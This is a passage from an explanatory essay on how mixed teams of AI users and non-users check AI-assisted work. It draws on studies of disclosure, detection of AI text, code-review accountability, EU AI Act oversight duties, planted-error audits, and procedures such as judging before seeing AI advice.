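*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that people can learn a human author's strengths and weaknesses, while a language model's are uneven and less predictable. If an author conceals their use of AI, a reviewer who knows them well may look for their usual mistakes and miss the model's. The second doctor might have known that the first was careful about doses and therefore not questioned the 50 mg.

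In an invented example, a reviewer has 40 notes and time to check ten closely. Ten of the notes are unverified AI drafts. A serious error appears in 20% of these and 4% of the other 30, which makes 3.2 errors on average. A reviewer who knows which notes are AI drafts can check those ten and reach two of the errors on average, while one who doesn't know and picks ten at random will reach 0.8.

But knowing that AI was involved helps only if the AI-drafted notes are worse. Suppose their authors had verified them and brought the error rate down to 2%. There would then be 1.4 errors on average. A reviewer who still checked only AI-drafted notes would reach 0.2 of those errors, compared with 0.35 for one who picked notes at random. Knowing which notes nobody had verified would help the reviewer more.

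Removing the signs of AI makes this harder to judge. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* distinguishes concealment, where people remove the signs to avoid stigma, from critique, where they remove them by improving the work. One lecturer did something close to both when he tried to keep his own voice by cutting the words his university lists as signs that students have used AI. A reviewer who finds no signs of AI can't tell whether the author corrected the facts or only changed the wording.

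In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft employees what counts as good and bad practice when a colleague's AI-assisted work reaches them. Of the roughly 990 people whose answers they analysed, 63.6% said the sender should read and verify the work before sharing it, 11.9% mentioned disclosing AI use, and 4.8% wanted senders to say what they had checked. These figures probably understate support for disclosure, since the question was open-ended and people wrote whatever came to mind. But 5.0% thought special disclosure was unnecessary or that people should have to justify not using AI.

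Some of these employees also objected to colleagues who sent unread AI output with a request to verify it. Asking is honest and gives the reviewer more information than saying nothing would. But it also shifts the author's share of the checking to the reviewer, who often knows less about the work.

A plain "AI was used" label will probably become less informative over time. *Inspired or entitled?* makes the related point that as AI tools become standard, people learn less about colleagues from knowing who uses them. People may welcome more detail, at least outside the office. About two thirds of the news readers in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* preferred detailed disclosures, and some kinds of disclosure did not reduce their trust.

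### Who can recognise undisclosed AI work?

Heavy AI users seem to be good at spotting AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to judge whether 300 non-fiction articles came from a human or an AI. The majority vote of five people who often wrote with AI was wrong about only one. The five had no special training, and they did well even when the researchers had paraphrased the AI text or tried to make it sound more human.

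A single reviewer at work would probably do worse. Five people who each misjudged about 7% of articles, independently of one another, would also get only about one in 300 wrong by majority vote. The experiment used whole articles, but much writing at work mixes human and AI text or is only a few lines long. Its AI text came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, which are now old. Text from newer models may lack some of the patterns that gave these models away and contain new ones, so the result is weak evidence about how well people can spot AI text in late 2026.

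Reviewers look for signs of AI use. In the Microsoft survey, 15.0% of respondents complained about unreviewed output or described signs, such as stock phrases and long dashes, that they took as evidence of it. Choudhuri and colleagues did not test whether these guesses were right. Such guesses could lead reviewers to distrust a careful author who likes dashes and trust someone who deleted them from a draft without reading it.

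These results suggest that in mixed teams, authors have the most reason to hide their AI use from non-users, who are probably also the least able to recognise it. Heavy users are more likely to notice it, but they may rely on the same tool and miss the same errors.

### Whose code is it?

Software developers' answer to undisclosed AI use is that whoever submits the code is responsible for it. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts about "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated content. Posters widely endorsed the norm "It's not AI's code, it's my code", and some employers had made it a formal rule. The researchers searched for "ai slop", so their sample is mostly complaints and does not show how common the problem is.

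Under the norm that authors own their code, the author answers for a fault even if nobody looked for it. One reviewer in these discussions felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Another did not assume that an author understood the code they owned. This reviewer asked the author whether they knew what the code did, and refused to approve the change when they did not.

Project teams seem to be moving towards a similar standard, though not everyone agrees on what it requires. For *AI Hasn't Fixed Teamwork, But It Shifted Collaborative Culture*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people at a remote software organisation in 2023 and ten of them again in 2025. In 2023, many hoped AI would clarify who was responsible for what. By 2025, problems with accountability remained, and people used AI mainly for their own tasks. One interviewee thought it didn't matter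 how a colleague produced something as long as they could explain it. Another said AI use would be a problem only if people hid it.

Under the first standard, heavy users could say nothing about AI if they understood the result, while under the second they could disclose the AI without understanding what it had written. A reviewer needs the author to understand the work, and disclosure helps show where that understanding may have failed.

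Heavy AI use can also lower trust among colleagues who use AI themselves. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 158 software engineers in October 2024 and 101 in April 2025. In the second survey, one engineer reported trusting colleagues who lean on AI "much less to know what exactly their code is doing". The study did not count how many others agreed. But only people who used AI coding assistants could take part, so a non-user's prejudice cannot explain the comment.

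Accountability changes again when the reviewer is an AI. *Accountability in Code Review* (Alami, Jensen and Ernst, 2025) treats accountability as a part of any social system that helps keep the system stable. A later study, *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami et al., 2025), found that engineers who review one another's code feel a shared obligation to the team as well as a personal one. When a language model reviewed their code, only the personal obligation remained. Engineers still felt responsible for deciding which of its comments to accept, but they answered to their own standards instead of to a colleague.

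An engineer who checks code carefully mainly to avoid embarrassment in front of colleagues has less reason to do so when only a model will review it, though a conscientious engineer might check just as carefully either way. If a human then approves the change based on the AI review, the author may also assume that this person has checked it, much as people in Cymek's experiments left the checking to their partners.

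### What the law and professional rules require

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer can't meet this requirement just by having whoever is available sign off.

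Under Article 14, if a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, at least two competent people must also separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control.

Most AI scribes and coding assistants are probably not high-risk systems, so these duties would not cover much of the work described here. Article 4 covers any AI system. In its original form, which took effect in February 2025, it requires organisations to take measures to give staff who use AI enough AI literacy, but it does not require staff to tell one another when they have used AI.

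The original Act would have applied Articles 14 and 26 to most high-risk uses from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It also proposed that governments and the Commission encourage AI literacy, replacing the duty on organisations. Employers can find the final dates and wording in the Act as amended in 2026.

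Ahpra, the agency that regulates Australia's health professions, makes clinicians who use an AI scribe responsible for checking that its records are accurate, so the first doctor in the clinic example could not blame the scribe for the 50 mg. Ahpra also expects clinicians to tell patients about their use of AI, so the patient might know about the scribe when the second doctor does not.

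## How can a mixed team measure and improve its checking?

A team can find out how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors in test material and counting how many they catch. Making someone responsible for checking AI output doesn't provide this information. The audit takes effort, but the figures most teams already collect are poor substitutes.

### Why everyday figures mislead

The number of errors reviewers find is a misleading measure of checking because nobody knows how many errors there were to find. Counts of how often people interrupt a coding agent have the same problem. A team whose reviewers find 20 errors a month looks better than one whose reviewers find 12. But if the first team's work contained 40 errors and the second's contained 15, the first team's reviewers missed half of them and the second's missed a fifth.

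Approval rates have the same problem, since a high rate may mean that the authors are careful. Review speed is also a poor measure, because a quick review of a small change can be thorough, and a slow review can still miss a lot, as Atlassian's test showed.

Reviewers' impressions are also unreliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. They told participants that the system was 96% accurate, then made it worse in stages, from 90% correct on the first ten recordings to 0% on the last ten. Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported noticing the decline, and only 37.5% did when asked directly whether the system had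 changed.

### An audit with planted errors

A team can audit itself with a simpler version of the experiment outlined earlier. It first records whether the author and the reviewer of each piece of work used AI. Managers should keep these records out of performance reviews, or people will have another reason to hide their AI use.

The team then plants each realistic error in two versions of an old or invented case, one drafted by AI and one written by hand. Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues (2014), in *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues*, did something similar with two simulated intensive-care patients, whose electronic records each contained 14 safety issues. Everyday users had missed most such issues in the group's earlier simulations. Planted errors should never enter a live record, where a colleague could act on them before the test ends.

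Some errors are much easier to find than others. In *Room of errors simulation for improving patient safety knowledge*, eight teams of nursing students searched for staged hazards. Every team found several, but only one noticed that the bedsheets were soiled. If one pairing of author and reviewer gets the easy errors and another gets the hard ones, their miss rates cannot be compared fairly. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of code review, addressed this by spreading its planted faults over code with and without AI labels and varying the order in which reviewers saw the changes.

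Next, the team assigns reviewers at random, so the most trusted people don't get all the hardest work. Each planted error should go to all four pairings of AI users and non-users, but nobody should see the same error twice. Some items should contain no planted error, so the audit also measures false alarms. Reviewers should know that some items are tests, but not which ones. They may still check more carefully than usual, as Cymek's participants did when they expected personal feedback, so the audit could understate the everyday miss rate.

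Finally, the team compares the miss rates and false alarms of the four pairings. In an invented example, AI users wrote the drafts and each pairing received 50 planted errors. Reviewers who use AI caught 30 of them and reviewers who don't caught 38, so their miss rates were 40% and 24%. The margin of error on the 16-point gap is:

1.96 × √[(0.40 × 0.60)/50 + (0.24 × 0.76)/50] ≈ 0.18, or 18 percentage points

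| Planted errors per pairing | Caught by AI users | Caught by non-users | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 38 | 16 points | −2 to 34 points |
| 200 | 120 | 152 | 16 points | 7 to 25 points |

With 50 errors per pairing, the AI users could actually be slightly better than the non-users at catching errors, or far worse. That is too little evidence to justify reorganising the team's reviewing. With 200 errors per pairing and the same catch rates, the margin of error shrinks to about 9 percentage points, and the non-users probably do catch more.

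Even this is too optimistic for a small team, because the formula treats every planted error as an independent test. Some people are more careful than others, so 40 errors checked by one reviewer provide less information than one error checked by each of 40 reviewers. Suppose the correlation between one person's results on different errors is 0.1. The margin on the larger audit would then be about 12 points with 20 reviewers checking ten errors each, and about 20 points with five reviewers checking 40 each, which is slightly wider than the simple formula gave for 50 errors.

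A six-person team would therefore have to pool its results with those of similar teams. Repeating the audit would also help, but less, because the same few people would be reviewing each time. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes one possible schedule of ten sessions over three months, with 18 chest X-rays per reader in each session. Its designers calculated that this would be enough to detect a medium-sized change in how often readers agree with the AI. But agreement can rise because the AI has improved or because readers have stopped checking, and a team can only tell which by using cases with known answers.

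A gap between AI users and non-users may also reflect who chose to use AI rather than how AI affected their reviewing. A team can separate these two explanations by asking willing reviewers to check some items with the tool and some without it. This compares each person with themselves, so differences in how careful people are matter much less.

The team should introduce a remedy for a random half of the reviewers first, because reviewers could do better in a second audit simply from having taken part in the first. Stephenson and colleagues found that taking part in a simulation improved people's recognition of safety issues.

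### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Asking people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's has the most experimental evidence of the remedies considered here, but the results conflict.

The best result comes from *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). Trainee teachers at a Chinese university read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI recommendations were deliberately misleading. In those cases, trainees who made their own judgment before seeing the recommendation got both the plan and the reason right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the recommendation first. They copied the misleading advice completely in 26% of cases, compared with 47% for the other group. When the advice was good, the two groups scored 65.2% and 66.2%,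 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Most tools people use at work are wrong much less than half the time. If the one-point loss in accuracy under good advice were real, judging first would raise overall accuracy only when more than about 6% of the advice was misleading. With a more reliable tool, judging first would slightly lower overall accuracy, but it might still be worthwhile if the tool's rare errors were serious.

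Schlicker and colleagues found no such protection. They also had half of their participants judge first. On the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong, this group got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. As the experiment went on, the participants who judged first became less confident, though their answers before seeing the AI's were no less accurate. They may have doubted themselves because they believed the AI was 96% accurate. Yan's participants could go back to written evidence in the scenario, which probably made a wrong recommendation easier to dismiss.

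People who judge first can also become too attached to their own answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested 19 veterinary radiologists on X-rays of dogs. Those who judged first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely revised their diagnoses. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. In a team, this could remove the check that the procedure was supposed to strengthen.

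Judging a case before seeing the AI's analysis seems to add only a modest amount of time. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who judged first took an average of 688 seconds per case and scored 82%, while those who saw the AI's analysis first took 631 seconds and scored 85%. Neither difference was statistically significant. After the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the procedure, the time difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first also did about 9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

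The same trial suggests that reviewers should also withhold their first judgement from the tool. In the 58 cases that Everett and colleagues examined, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The doctors' input seems to have influenced the AI, so its agreement with them was only weak evidence that they were right.

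Judging first is harder when checking an AI-drafted note, since the reviewer has to read the draft at some point. But a nurse could look up the patient's allergies and current doses before opening the note, which would take much less time than reconstructing the whole consultation. Judging first may help least when people are rushed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave about equal weight to their own first assessment and the AI's, and they gave the AI's more weight under time pressure.

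### Prompts that make people think

An easier approach is to ask people a question before they can accept the AI's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested this on 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, and a third did both. The fourth group just clicked "Proceed".

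No prompt made people significantly more accurate, or less likely to accept a faulty draft, than the "Proceed" button did. The question about assumptions did better than the question about failure, but this result is shaky because that question produced the highest accuracy in the raw results and the lowest in the paper's adjusted model.

The researchers also interviewed 12 people who had tried both questions and the plain button. Nobody thought the plain button was best for critical thinking. A prompt can evidently make people feel they are thinking harder without helping them catch more errors, so a team should judge prompts by miss rates, not by whether reviewers like them.

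Other evidence is mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), in one-off decisions, techniques that interrupt automatic acceptance have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three such techniques failed, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* also describes five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch.

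That last result suggests making verification easier instead of telling people to think harder. For example, a scribe could link each sentence in a note to the matching moment in the recording. The author, or a colleague with access to the recording, could then check a dose in a few seconds.

### Choosing the second reviewer

If a colleague who hasn't seen the AI's answer is valuable, a team could save that person for the cases that need them most. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a scheme in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has had no AI advice decides.

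Berger and colleagues combined people's recorded answers from ten existing datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The scheme was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

But the scheme was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary AI advice on cases the AI got wrong. It was about 10 points more accurate on cases the AI got right, and the average improved because the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI disagreed with someone who had the correct answer, that person kept their answer 80% of the time, while a second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. A team that adopted the scheme could make better decisions overall but catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

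A strong performer as the second person produced large gains, while a weak one made the scheme less accurate than ordinary AI advice, so being a non-user is not enough to qualify someone for the role. These results come from recombined answers, though, so nobody had to overrule a colleague or explain a decision to them.

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, points out that a human arbiter can correct the AI's errors only if the human readers don't make the same ones. An audit could show which colleagues miss different errors from the AI and from one another. A team could then pair people on that basis, whether or not they use AI themselves.

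A team could also give the reviewer a different AI tool, but none of the experiments described here tested this. Different models share many mistakes, so the team would have to run both tools on errors it had planted itself to find out how independent their mistakes are.

Reviewers who use AI might benefit from reading its comments only after they have checked the code themselves. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of programs with planted problems. Those who received a review written by a language model kept 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the code it flagged. They did not find a larger number of serious problems than developers who worked without it. Reviewers saved no time even when the supplied review listed every planted problem correctly. Today's models would find more problems, but reviewers could still neglect code that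 a model doesn't flag.

### When advisers disagree openly

A mixed team may also benefit from seeing where its members disagree. The closest experimental evidence comes from panels of AI advisers. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked people to predict someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Participants made their own prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

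Three AIs produced more accurate final answers than one on the income and dating tasks, but not on the reoffending task. Five AIs brought no significant improvement over one on any task.

Disagreement among the AIs helped people who were already right keep their answers. When all three AIs wrongly contradicted them, participants kept their correct answer only 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the task. When one of the three agreed with them, they kept it 60% to 75% of the time. But disagreement also made people who were wrong less likely to correct themselves. They switched to the right answer 54% to 90% of the time when all three AIs recommended it, and only 31% to 46% of the time when two did. With five AIs, a three-to-two split did not improve accuracy, and people became less confident on two of the tasks.

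The AIs in this study were simple prediction models with explanations written by GPT-4o, and nobody had to challenge a colleague. Still, the results suggest that a reviewer's objection should stay visible to whoever makes the final decision, even if most of the team disagrees with it. They also suggest that someone must settle the disagreement from the evidence, because a list of conflicting opinions may leave people unsure.

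### Keeping the practice going

A good procedure helps only if people keep following it. Atomic Object's *Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment* is one developer's account of a team that made human review optional, so that an AI tool's approval was enough to merge a change. The team agreed to keep sharing changes with one another and to ask for a human reviewer on risky ones, but it abandoned most of these norms within a few weeks as pressure to deliver grew. It also never made the investment in automated tests that it had called more important.

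One developer thought an AI reviewer was good at finding bugs, but it didn't suggest improvements or point out that someone had already solved the problem elsewhere. Teammates lost track of one another's work, which made it harder to help each other. The developer later found optional review more manageable on a smaller team that shared an office. Nobody counted missed errors on either team, so this account is better evidence of how quickly optional review can lapse than of how it affects quality.

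A team can make its most important checks harder to skip, for example by setting its software to block a risky change until a named colleague approves it. This would not guarantee a careful review, but it would prevent the team from dropping the review without deciding to.

Peer trainers, colleagues who learn a tool early and help others during a rollout, might also help maintain good habits. They could teach non-users how the tool tends to fail, using errors the team missed in its own audit as examples. None of the studies cited here measured whether peer trainers reduce missed errors or how much time the trainers need. Peer trainers could also spread bad habits, as colleagues spread workarounds in the Dutch hospital. Training about automation bias helped Skitka's students resist wrong instructions but did not help them notice missing warnings, so trainers should probably have people practise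 both.

### When to equalise adoption

Giving everyone the tool is the better remedy when people working without it miss many errors it would catch. In Everett's study, doctors scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% after consulting the AI. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI's AI critics caught many more planted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors took a median of 50 minutes. The contractors were not the best programmers available, but AI reviewers have also improved a great deal since then.

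An unassisted colleague can still be useful as a second checker, but if that person is the only checker, patients or customers suffer the consequences of whatever the checker misses. Equalising adoption also makes sense when reviewers cannot judge AI-drafted work because they have never seen how the tool fails, or when a few light users are doing most of the reviewing. In those cases, reviewers will need training and time to practise as well as access to the tool.

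Keeping someone unassisted for the team's benefit can also be unfair to them. They may work more slowly than their colleagues while facing the same targets, and they get less practice with tools that a future employer may expect them to know. This is less of a problem if they prefer to work without AI, but their manager should still allow for the extra time and let them change their mind.

A team could spread the burden of unaided review by rotating it. Each person could do one review in ten without AI, or at least finish it before opening the AI's comments. The team would get some independent checks without denying anyone the tool, and everyone would keep practising checking unaided. No experiment described here tested such a rota. A team that tries it should start with work where an extra missed error would do little harm, and use planted errors to find out whether the unaided reviews catch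 anything that the AI-assisted ones miss.
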